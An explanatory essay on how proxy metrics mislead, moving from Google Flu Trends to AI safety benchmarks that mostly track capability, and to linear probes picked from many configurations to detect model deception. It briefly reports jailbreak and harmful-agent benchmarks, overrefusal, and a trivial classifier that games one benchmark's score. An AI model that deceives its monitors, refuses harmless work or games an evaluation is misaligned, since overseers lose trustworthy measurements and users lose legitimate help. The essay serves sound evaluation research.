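Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, ran a placebo test. They took the names of 200 medical conditions, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, and applied a similar trading rule, with a ten-week average, to a fund that follows the S&P 500. They scored each term by the t-statistic of its weekly returns, which roughly follows a standard normal distribution for an unrelated term. The arcade game "Moon Patrol" scored 2.7, and "bone cancer" and the car "Shelby GT 500" both scored 2.4. The best financial terms, "Nasdaq" and "investment", scored 2.0. The best of 400 independent,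 unrelated terms should typically reach about 2.9, so the score for "Moon Patrol" is not unusual.

They then varied the length of the average from 2 to 30 weeks. "Moon Patrol" kept its high score over a wider range of lengths than "debt" did. Averages over ten and eleven weeks use nearly the same data, so a chance match at one length will usually persist at the next. Such stability can therefore arise by chance, though analysts often take it as a sign that a result is real.

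With a more sophisticated trading system, none of the four sets of keywords predicted the index significantly. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed still agreed that search data contain some predictive information, because the same system made money with other keywords applied to "suitable assets". Their discussion of this result doesn't explain how they chose those keywords and assets, so it is open to their own objection. In a follow-up, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, they call the choice of keywords by far the greatest source of bias in such tests. They also found that their system's returns depended only weakly on the kind of data they used, including past prices.

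Comparison with a placebo can also support a candidate. *Can We Predict the Financial Markets Based on Google's Search Queries?* (2016) compared a trading strategy using the word "stock" with strategies using random dictionary words, and reported positive results, particularly during the crisis of 2009. This is better evidence than a high rank on a list, but a single crisis is closer to one observation than to dozens, even though it lasted dozens of weeks.

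## When is a top-ranked match real and still a bad proxy?

A match can be far too strong to be due to chance and still be a bad proxy. In the United States, searches for "high school basketball" rise and fall with flu because the basketball and flu seasons overlap. Data from more winters would only confirm this correlation, but a health department that relied on it would get no warning of an outbreak in May.

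A proxy can fail in four ways. It may have matched the target by chance, as "pci express slot" presumably matched the food-stamp data. A confounder, a third factor such as winter, may move both the proxy and the target. The relation between them may drift, for instance if people with flu start typing different words. Or the relation may break because people act on the proxy. If hospitals received money in proportion to local flu searches, their staff would have a reason to search for flu.

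A correction for multiple comparisons deals only with chance. It tests whether the top score exceeds what the best of many unrelated candidates would reach, and a confounded candidate can pass because it really is correlated with the target. Suppose a metric and a target each correlate at 0.6 with general capability and are otherwise unconnected. They will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Among 80 metrics compared across 18 models, this would not stand out, because chance alone typically produces a top correlation of 0.55. Across 400 independent models, the chance maximum is only 0.12, so 0.36 looks conclusive. The extra data correctly rule out chance, but the metric is no better a proxy than it was with 18 models.

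### How Google Flu Trends chose its queries

The target of Google Flu Trends was the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure after a delay of one to two weeks, and Google wanted to estimate it sooner. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google chose the queries from the 50 million most common US searches. The CDC data covered 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007 for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points. All of these weeks fell within flu seasons, because the CDC gave no figures for the rest of the year.

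They scored each query in each region by fitting a simple model to 96 weeks and correlating its predictions with the CDC figures for the other 32. They did this four times per region, leaving out different weeks each time, and averaged the 36 results. Then they added up the searches for different numbers of top-ranked queries and found that the total for the top 45 best predicted the left-out weeks. The final model had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC data.

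If all 1,152 points were independent, the best of 50 million unrelated queries would reach a correlation of only about 0.17. But flu levels are similar across regions and from one week to the next. By Zhang's formula, chance could produce a correlation of 0.9 if the points held only as much information as 23 independent observations, which is conceivable because the data cover only four winters.

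A test on held-out data is the better argument against chance. The model's mean correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, that Ginsberg and colleagues had set aside. A chance match is unlikely to continue into a new season. But the test couldn't rule out winter as a confounder, because the held-out weeks also came from flu seasons, and a model built on basketball searches might have done well too. Scoring by region helped somewhat with this, since flu peaks in different weeks in different regions and a query that only follows the calendar can't match those differences.

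Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the developers of Google Flu Trends had weeded out seasonal terms such as basketball, and that this should have warned them. The developers, Ginsberg and colleagues, don't mention removing anything by hand. They considered filtering queries by topic but decided against it, partly because unrelated queries at the top of the list would have shown that the method didn't work. By their account, the basketball queries ranked below the cut-off. All of the top 45 queries were related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, and the fit dropped sharply after the 81st, "oscar nominations".

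The seasonal queries were therefore close behind the medical ones. Some medical queries may have been partly seasonal too, since people also get bronchitis and pneumonia from other winter infections.

### The errors of 2009 and 2013

In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread through the United States outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Flu Trends picked up only 3% of the national excess in visits for flu-like illness, meaning visits above the normal level for the time of year. Google launched a new model in September 2009, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated 2.7 times the actual excess. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' figure for doctor's visits was more than double the CDC's.

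An analyst who checked only the correlation would have missed both errors. Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.91 for the spring of 2009 and 0.90 for the winter of 2012–13. The Pearson correlation ignores scale, so doubling every estimate leaves it unchanged.

Google and the CDC examined the 2009 failure together. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found a much lower correlation for the first wave of the pandemic, r = 0.29. They dated the start of the wave four weeks earlier than Olson and colleagues did and left out the two weeks of heaviest media coverage. With only about 15 weeks to compare, such choices can greatly change the correlation.

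The queries that failed were searches for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, which made up 42% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the amount of flu would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the CDC data. The target may also have shifted, since people seem to have gone to the doctor with milder symptoms in the first weeks. The new model used about 160 queries, most containing the word "flu", and correlated at 0.95 with the first wave. But Google had used that wave to build the model, so the correlation isn't evidence that it would have caught the pandemic.

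The overestimates of 2012–13 are harder to explain. Lazer and colleagues point out that Flu Trends had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so a single winter of alarm in the media, which many blamed, can't account for the errors. They suspect changes to Google's search engine, which in 2011 began suggesting additional searches and in early 2012 began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Using Google Correlate, they found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders couldn't test this explanation directly.

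### Chance, winter or changed behaviour?

Lazer and colleagues argue that searching 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points was likely to turn up terms that are unrelated to flu and so don't predict it. They also call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". This is a different criticism, because a winter detector does predict flu as long as flu comes in winter. Three years earlier, Cook and colleagues had reported that the model did as well on a held-out season as on the seasons used to fit it, and took this as a sign that it was not overfitted. This result is good evidence against chance matching, but it doesn't rule out a winter detector.

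The timing of Flu Trends' failures helps to tell their causes apart. A chance match should fail as soon as new data arrive, but Flu Trends passed its test on 2007–08 and still had an R² of at least 0.75, nationally and in the Mid-Atlantic region, until the pandemic began. Chance therefore probably contributed little to its failures in 2009 and 2012–13. A confounded proxy fails when the confounder and the target separate, as winter and flu did when flu arrived in spring 2009. But the original model can't have tracked only winter, because its estimates, though too low, peaked in the same week as the epidemic in October 2009. The 2012–13 error points to drift, because it came in an ordinary flu season from a model that had followed flu closely in its first two seasons.

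Drift is the easiest of these problems to repair if the target is still being measured. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defend the service on these grounds. They adjusted each week's estimate using the CDC's and Flu Trends' figures for the previous three weeks. This cut the mean squared error by 89% in 2012–13 and by 44% over the other seasons they tested. They add that critics judged Flu Trends against final CDC figures, which nobody had at the time. Even so, Flu Trends' mean squared error in ordinary seasons was 2.5 times that of the CDC's first estimates. An AI developer who adopts a proxy to avoid paying for an expensive test gives up the data needed for this repair.

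### General capability as a confounder

Models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on most benchmarks, whatever their subject. General capability can therefore make a "safety" score correlate with a safety target, just as winter makes basketball correlate with flu.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the extent of this. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and standardised the scores on each benchmark. The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each of several dozen safety measures, reversing measures where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

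| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | lack of bias in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
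| WMDP, biosecurity | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score includes a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so it improves even when calibration doesn't.

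A safety benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it measures capability, or because greater capability makes models safer in the respect it tests, as it plausibly does for avoiding misconceptions. In both cases, the benchmark adds little to what a capability score already shows about a model. The difference matters when evaluators use the benchmark as a proxy for something else, such as deception, which greater capability may not reduce.

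The models in that study are now old, but newer work has found the same pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may get this wrong, but so may one that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias test developers report when they release a model.

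Besides capability, the way answers are graded can be a confounder. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as the grader, and that this mattered more than whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing.

Some safety measures are only weakly correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour and their ratings on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. A measure's correlation with capability can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but among their chat models its correlation with capability was 0.82.

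### Holding capability fixed

Partial correlation shows how closely two measures agree among models of equal capability. The analyst predicts each measure from capability with a straight line, keeps the part that the line doesn't explain, and correlates the two leftovers. For a cheap safety score x, a costly safety test y and capability z, the result is

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

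Suppose x and y correlate at 0.80 across models, which looks excellent for a proxy, and each correlates at 0.90 with capability. Then

partial r = (0.80 − 0.81) / √(0.19 × 0.19) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05

Among equally capable models, the proxy score is almost no help in predicting the result of the test it stands in for. If the proxy and the test had each correlated at only 0.50 with capability, the same 0.80 correlation between them would have given a partial correlation of 0.73 after controlling for capability, and most of their agreement would have come from something other than capability.

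The method needs a good measure of capability. If the evaluator's benchmarks correlate at 0.95 with true capability, the two correlations of 0.90 appear as 0.855, and the partial correlation is 0.26 instead of −0.05. With several hundred models, this leftover confounding would be statistically significant. With 18 models, the estimate is very rough, because two measures with no link beyond capability will show a partial correlation between −0.48 and 0.48 in 95% of cases.

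Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a rank version of the method to safety benchmarks for AI agents, measuring capability with two knowledge tests. They first checked whether the safety scores predicted success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Capability correlated with success at 0.60, but with capability held fixed, no safety score correlated with success more strongly than 0.23 in either direction. They had only about 20 models, so they could easily have missed a moderate relation.

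One relation did remain, between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The partial correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 that allows for similarities between models from the same developer. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree. The result supports using one as a rough proxy for the other, but not for safety in general.

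The same study also contains a chance correlation. Across the first seven models, AgentHarm seemed to conflict with another safety benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Adding models removed this correlation, but would not have removed one caused by a confounder.

Holding capability fixed is sometimes wrong. If the target is accuracy on a difficult benchmark, capability is much of what the developer wants to predict, so removing it would discard useful information.

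### When people act on the proxy

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means a goal that people pursue. Writers on AI alignment commonly distinguish four forms of the law.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law can occur even when the relationship between the proxy and the quantity of interest stays the same. If the two correlate at 0.8, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy should be expected to be only 1.6 standard deviations above average on the quantity of interest. Choosing the highest scorer selects partly for luck, an effect closely related to the winner's curse.

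In the extremal form, the relation holds over the usual range and fails beyond it. Training a model to refuse more requests may make it safer at first, but eventually it will refuse harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of excessive refusal.

When a third factor drives both a proxy and its target, changing the proxy may not change the target. Searches for basketball and flu both rise in winter, but advertising basketball would not spread flu. Similarly, a developer who raises a safety score by training a larger model may not have changed the behaviour the score was meant to track. This is why researchers test whether changing a model's internal features changes its behaviour.

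In the adversarial form, someone exploits the proxy for their own ends. Lazer and colleagues saw no sign of this in Flu Trends, but they mention political campaigns that manipulated Twitter because journalists were watching what was popular there. Some AI benchmarks would be very easy to exploit. In R-Judge, a model has to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of flagged records that are in fact unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models they tested. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the same program 0.5, no better than guessing.

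## How far does the risk apply to proxy metrics chosen across models?

Choosing a proxy metric by comparing models carries the highest risk of chance matches in AI evaluation. Each model supplies only one data point, evaluators often have only a few dozen models, and many of those are related. Patel and colleagues compared 80 metrics across 18 models, and chance could have produced much of the best single metric's score. Chance is a less likely explanation for their best combinations of metrics, which also ranked models well on benchmarks not used to select them.

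### A model counts once

Asking a model more questions makes its score more precise, but it doesn't add another model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating a model's responses as if they came from separate participants, an error known as pseudoreplication. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), 28 models answered about 330 forecasting questions, giving 9,240 question-model pairs, but each correlation across models still had only 28 data points.

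With so few models, even a metric chosen in advance is hard to judge. If its correlation with the target is 0.6 across 18 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The interval is narrow only when the correlation is close to 1, as when the proxy is a shortened version of the target. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared small versions of document-search benchmarks with the full ones. One of its intervals, based on 18 models, ran from 0.91 to almost 1, but most proxies are much less similar to their targets.

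### How much do related models add?

Developers release models in families of several sizes, and other developers build on them, so results from related models partly repeat the same observation. Researchers who compare societies or species have the same problem, which *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces to Francis Galton in 1889. Felsenstein showed in 1985 that statistical tests that treat related species as independent exaggerate significance. Language models can be arranged in family trees too. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructed known families from the models' outputs alone, and used the distance between models to predict their benchmark scores.

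*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Models shared more errors if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and accurate models shared more errors than weak ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so some relationships may be hidden.

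Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such overlap into an effective number. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39. For k models with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 2.2 for these nine. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

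Despite this result, nine models may be worth more than two in a screen of metrics, because a correlation across models depends only on how they differ from the average. If every model misses the same misleading question, all their scores fall equally and their ranking stays the same. What matters is therefore how much more alike models are within a family than between families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families for 17 models that process images and text. If the 0.53 is common to all models and cancels out, the remaining correlation within families is (0.67 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.3. Even this may be too high for other tasks. Among 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors, but the correlation was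 not distinguishably higher within families than between them.

For a screen, let a be the correlation between a metric's scores for two models of the same family, leaving out whatever all models share, and let b be the same for the target. If n models come from families of m members each, the effective number of models is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

As with drifting time series, the effect depends on the product of the metric's and the target's family resemblance, so resemblance does no harm unless both have it. The 18 models in Patel and colleagues' study came from families of very unequal size. Nine were built on Qwen3, three on Qwen2.5, two each on Llama 3 and Ministral, and one each on OLMo 3 and SmolLM3. The table applies a version of the formula adapted for unequal families to this mix.

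| Resemblance within families (a = b) | Effective number of models | Typical best chance correlation among 80 independent metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.80 |

Nobody has measured which row applies. The nine Qwen3 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and differ widely in ability, which suggests that one of the upper rows applies.

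A cautious analyst can count each model family once. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), which studied debates among copies of the same model, did this by averaging its 14 models into seven families. The main correlation was still 0.89, with a p-value of 0.012. Controlling for the models' initial accuracy lowered the correlation to 0.77 and raised the p-value to 0.088. With only seven observations, even a correlation that high may be due to chance.

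### Eighty metrics and eighteen models

Patel and colleagues wanted to rank models on a difficult benchmark without running it. Their six benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three strong models wrote the solutions that the 18 candidate models read.

The researchers first used all the data to choose the metric with the highest average rank correlation with accuracy across the six benchmarks. This metric measured how often the model's top guess was the token in the written solution, with extra weight on rare tokens. They also looked for the best weighted combination of three metrics.

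Patel and colleagues call these results upper bounds, because someone who needs a proxy won't have scores on the target benchmark. They therefore repeated the selection with cross-validation, leaving out some of the data for testing. For each of the 15 ways to leave out two of the six benchmarks, they drew 60% of the models at random, about 11, and chose the proxy using only those models and the four remaining benchmarks. They measured how well the chosen proxy ranked all 18 models on the two benchmarks left out. They repeated this with 20 random draws of models and averaged the results.

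They also tested RankSVM, which gives each of the 80 metrics a weight. It learns the weights from pairs of models, so that the better model in each pair tends to get the higher weighted total. For comparison, they used ordinary loss on a sample of web pages, which measures how badly a model predicts the text.

| Proxy | Mean rank correlation, chosen with all data in view | Mean rank correlation, chosen on other benchmarks |
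|---|---|---|
| Best single metric | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| RankSVM on all 80 | not reported | 0.81 |
| Ordinary loss (nothing chosen) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

### Could chance have produced 0.62 and 0.88?

With 80 metrics and 18 models, the highest correlation with a single benchmark would typically be 0.55 by chance, and one search in twenty would exceed 0.70. But 0.62 is an average over six benchmarks, and how much averaging lowers the chance baseline depends on how similarly the benchmarks rank the models. The best average would typically be only 0.24 if the rankings were unrelated, because chance matches would mostly cancel out, and 0.55 if the rankings were identical.

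Real benchmarks lie in between. The capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. If benchmarks correlate at that level and each metric ranks the models the same way on every benchmark, the best of 80 metrics would typically average 0.47 by chance and would exceed 0.60 one time in twenty. Six reasoning benchmarks probably correlate more strongly than that, especially across models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. If they correlate at 0.9, the best metric would typically average 0.53 and would exceed 0.67 one time in twenty. The observed 0.62 is higher than chance would typically produce, but not by much.

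Overlap among the metrics makes chance a weaker explanation. Of the 80 metrics, 32 measure whether the right token was among the model's top one, two, three or five guesses, so they must often agree. If the 80 were equivalent to ten independent metrics, the best average expected by chance would typically be only about 0.32 to 0.35, and it would exceed 0.56 less than one time in twenty. But similarities among related models raise the best average expected by chance. Patel and colleagues could settle the question by repeating the search many times, each time randomly reassigning the accuracies among the models in the same way for all six benchmarks.

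The combination of three metrics had far more opportunities to match by chance. There are 80 × 79 × 78 / 6 = 82,160 possible triplets, and Patel and colleagues tried a range of weights for each. With 80 unrelated metrics and 18 independent models, the best triplet would typically reach roughly 0.9 on one benchmark and about 0.8 on the average of six similar ones. The 0.88 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and all the support for the combinations has to come from the cross-validation.

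### What the cross-validation shows

The scores fell only slightly on the benchmarks left out, from 0.62 to 0.54 and from 0.88 to 0.78. But leaving out benchmarks gives little protection against chance matches when the benchmarks rank the models similarly. If benchmarks correlate at 0.68, a metric that by chance agrees with the ranking of these 18 models on four benchmarks will keep about 90% of its score on the other two.

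Leaving out models gives more protection, but here the protection was only partial. The final score covered all 18 models, including the 11 or so used for selection, so a chance match among those 11 still counted. If all 80 metrics were independent and unrelated to the target, the selected metric would typically score between 0.33 and 0.40 under this procedure. The best single metric scored higher, at 0.54, but the margin is small for 18 partly related models.

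The comparison with ordinary loss is also uneven, because the best single metric was chosen from a list and loss was not. Selection may have inflated the metric's 0.54 but not loss's 0.36, so the study doesn't establish that the metric predicts better than loss.

The case for the combinations is stronger. Even if RankSVM had ordered the 11 selected models perfectly, a correlation of 0.81 on all 18 would require about 0.5 on the other seven, since the overall correlation is roughly an average weighted by the number of models. The same reasoning gives about 0.4 for the combination of three. When Patel and colleagues used only half of the models and left out three benchmarks, RankSVM still scored 0.74, which again requires about 0.5 on the other half. A chance match would average about zero on the remaining models if they were unrelated to the selected ones.

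But many of the models are related. Nine of the 18 are built on Qwen3, so every sample of 11 included at least two of those nine. The draws therefore never tested whether a proxy chosen without Qwen3 models works on them. Some models from different families are also related, because five models built on Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. One of the three models that wrote the solutions also belongs to the wider Qwen3 family, and its relatives may predict its wording well for reasons other than ability.

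A proxy could not have reached 0.81 just by sorting large and small models within each family, because only 41 of the 153 possible pairs are from the same family. But its score could reflect which families happen to be good.

A stricter test would leave out whole model families as well as benchmarks, and score the proxy only on what was left out. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran such a test on methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. It left out one family at a time, such as the 58 or 59 Qwen models on a public leaderboard. The best method still did best, although its confidence interval now overlapped with those of some other methods. Patel and colleagues could choose a proxy on the nine Qwen3 models, test it on the other nine, and then do the reverse. Across nine independent models, an unrelated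 proxy would have a correlation between −0.67 and 0.67 95% of the time, so a correlation of 0.81 would be convincing but 0.54 would not.

The ±0.04 in RankSVM's reported score of 0.81 ± 0.04 is the spread between 20 random draws, all scored on the same 18 models, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with a different set of models. The spread falls to ±0.01 when each draw contains 90% of the models, because the draws are then almost identical. For a correlation of 0.81 across 18 independent models, the usual 95% interval is much wider, at about 0.55 to 0.93.

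Patel and colleagues also take it as evidence of a real signal that cross-validation chose the same single metric in 32% of cases, more often than any other. This evidence is weak because the draws share most of their models and benchmarks, so a metric that matched the shared data by chance would also be chosen repeatedly. The choice of triplet was less stable. The triplet chosen using all the data doesn't include the metric that cross-validation most often included, so we can't conclude much from which three metrics won.

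The held-out results show that the 80 metrics together contain information about which of these models reason well, and that weights learned on some reasoning benchmarks carry over to others. Much of this information may be about general capability, but that isn't a problem for this target. It remains unclear whether the weights would work for a new model family. Learning the weights also requires several benchmarks. With only one available for the selection, the score fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on the share of models used.

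### DataDecide: 25 sets of training data

Patel and colleagues also tested their metrics on DataDecide, a collection of models built for a different decision, which is how to choose the training text for a large model when it is too expensive to try the options on anything but small ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 bodies of text. The target is the ranking of the 25 by the average accuracy of the largest models on ten benchmarks, so each body of text is one observation.

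They measure success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of texts for which the small models correctly predict the better one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ranking the texts by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters scores about 0.8. The best of Patel and colleagues' 80 metrics exceeded 0.85 using about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed for a large model. Matching that result with benchmark accuracy would take about 10,000 times as much computing power as the metric used.

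This metric seems to have been chosen using the same 25 texts on which its score is reported, so some of its success may be luck. But with 25 independent texts, the best of 80 unrelated metrics would typically reach a decision accuracy of only about 0.67, and would exceed 0.73 one time in twenty. Searching ten times as many combinations of metric and model size would raise the typical figure to only 0.72. If the texts are independent, chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the metric's score of 0.85.

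The 25 texts are not fully independent. Five are versions of one collection, Dolma 1.7, with parts such as computer code or Reddit posts removed. Five more are differently filtered versions of a mixture called Falcon+CC, at least six come from another collection, DCLM, and three are blends of DCLM and Dolma. In all, the texts fall into nine such groups. If each group counted as a single observation, the best of 80 unrelated metrics would typically reach a correlation of about 0.8, and 0.85 would no longer be remarkable. Counting each group only once is the extreme case, since filtering can change a text's value considerably.

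In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues trained all models of a given size with the same recipe and varied only the text, so differences in size or training method can't produce a false match, as they can in a collection of released models. They also trained each of the largest models three times. For some texts, the standard deviation of accuracy across these runs was as high as 2 percentage points, so no proxy could predict every close comparison. They ran a much smaller screen than Patel and colleagues, comparing benchmark accuracy with four related measures, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On two programming benchmarks, using this probability instead of accuracy raised decision accuracy from little better than guessing to about 0.8.

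The winning metrics differ between the two tests. The best metric for ranking the texts was how often the right token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on common tokens. The same metric had a negative weight in the triplet that best ranked the 18 models. Patel and colleagues suggest that this corrects for agreement on easy tokens, which is plausible, but fitting noise can also reverse a sign. They conclude that no single metric is best everywhere, so a developer can't simply adopt the winner from either test.

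A decision accuracy of 0.85 also means that the proxy gets 45 of the 300 pairs wrong, and some of those may involve the best text. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a decision could lose in the worst case, given only the correlation between proxy and target. With K candidates, a Pearson correlation r rules out the largest possible loss only if 1 − r² is less than 2.92/K. For 25 candidates, r must be above about 0.94. Typical losses are far smaller, but a high correlation across all the candidates doesn't guarantee that the proxy ranks the best ones correctly.

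### Six models and a confidence interval

Small language models often learn from examples written by large ones, and developers need to know which large model writes the best examples. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) proposed a proxy to use when there is no human-labelled data to test on. The proxy is how well a small classifier trained on one large model's examples does on examples written by the other large models. The researchers compared it with eight alternatives, including vocabulary diversity, the size of the large model and a random choice.

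Cegin and colleagues had only six large models, but tested them on three tasks in 11 languages, giving 33 settings. In any one setting, even a single unrelated metric chosen in advance would have a correlation between −0.81 and 0.81 in 95% of cases. They therefore averaged each metric's correlation over the settings and plotted it with a confidence interval. RoSE's average was about 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero. The intervals for model size and for the number of valid examples included zero.

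This is more informative than a list of top scores because it shows which rival metrics have no demonstrated relation to the target. But all 33 settings use the same six models. If the interval reflects variation between settings, as it probably does, it shows how RoSE might do in another language but not how it might do with six other models. A metric that matched the overall quality of these six models by chance would do well in many of the settings.

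Two results make that less likely. First, ranking the models by size gives the same order in every setting, so its low average correlation suggests that the true order changed between settings or had little to do with size. Second, when Cegin and colleagues removed the largest model, RoSE's choices still came within 1.26 percentage points of the best possible classifier score, compared with 3.62 for the next-best metric.

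RoSE was also less likely to look good by chance than a metric picked from a search through 80, because its designers had a reason to expect it to work and compared it with only a handful of alternatives. It worked when the large models saw ten human-written examples per category before writing their own, but without these examples three other metrics did better.

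## How far does the risk apply to probes picked from many configurations?

Chance matches are a smaller danger for probes than for proxy metrics, because each data point is a response, and responses are easy to collect in large numbers. The best of 57 useless probes will typically look slightly informative on 150 responses, but no better than guessing on 5,000. A more serious danger is that a probe picked for one kind of deception fails on another, and testing it on more responses of the first kind won't reveal this.

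### The choices that multiply probes

Each setting that can be varied multiplies the number of candidate probes. Natarajan and colleagues could choose from 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, 12 sets of training statements, five ways of selecting tokens and three layers. That makes 10,260 combinations, not counting different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small. They trained 2,000 probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

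They then ran an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a score among the settings that could have caused it. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7%, the training statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

The 2,000 probes count as far fewer independent candidates, probably closer to 57 than to 2,000, because probes with the same instructions tend to score alike whatever their other settings. The instructions also overlap, as six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

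Some of the 70.6% may itself be due to chance. All 2,000 probes were tested on the same 150 validation responses, and a pair of instructions that happened to work well on those responses would have worked well on them at most layers.

The small share for the layer comes from comparing only layers 20, 25 and 31. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for social bias, covered every layer of two small models. It reports that the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points, and recommends scanning all layers of each new model. Picking the best layer from a scan inflates accuracy only slightly, at least in the one case where researchers measured it. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best of 12 layers was only 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than a layer chosen on separate data. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 12 layers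 amount to fewer than 12 independent candidates.

### How well does the best useless probe score?

Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

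A useless probe rarely scores exactly 0.5. On m honest and n deceptive responses, its AUC has a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses, the standard error of a useless probe's AUC is 0.082. Natarajan and colleagues took that many responses from each of three datasets, so the mean of the three AUCs has a standard error of 0.082/√3, or about 0.048. The best of 57 independent useless probes would typically score about 0.61, which is 2.25 standard errors above 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for other screens, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses.

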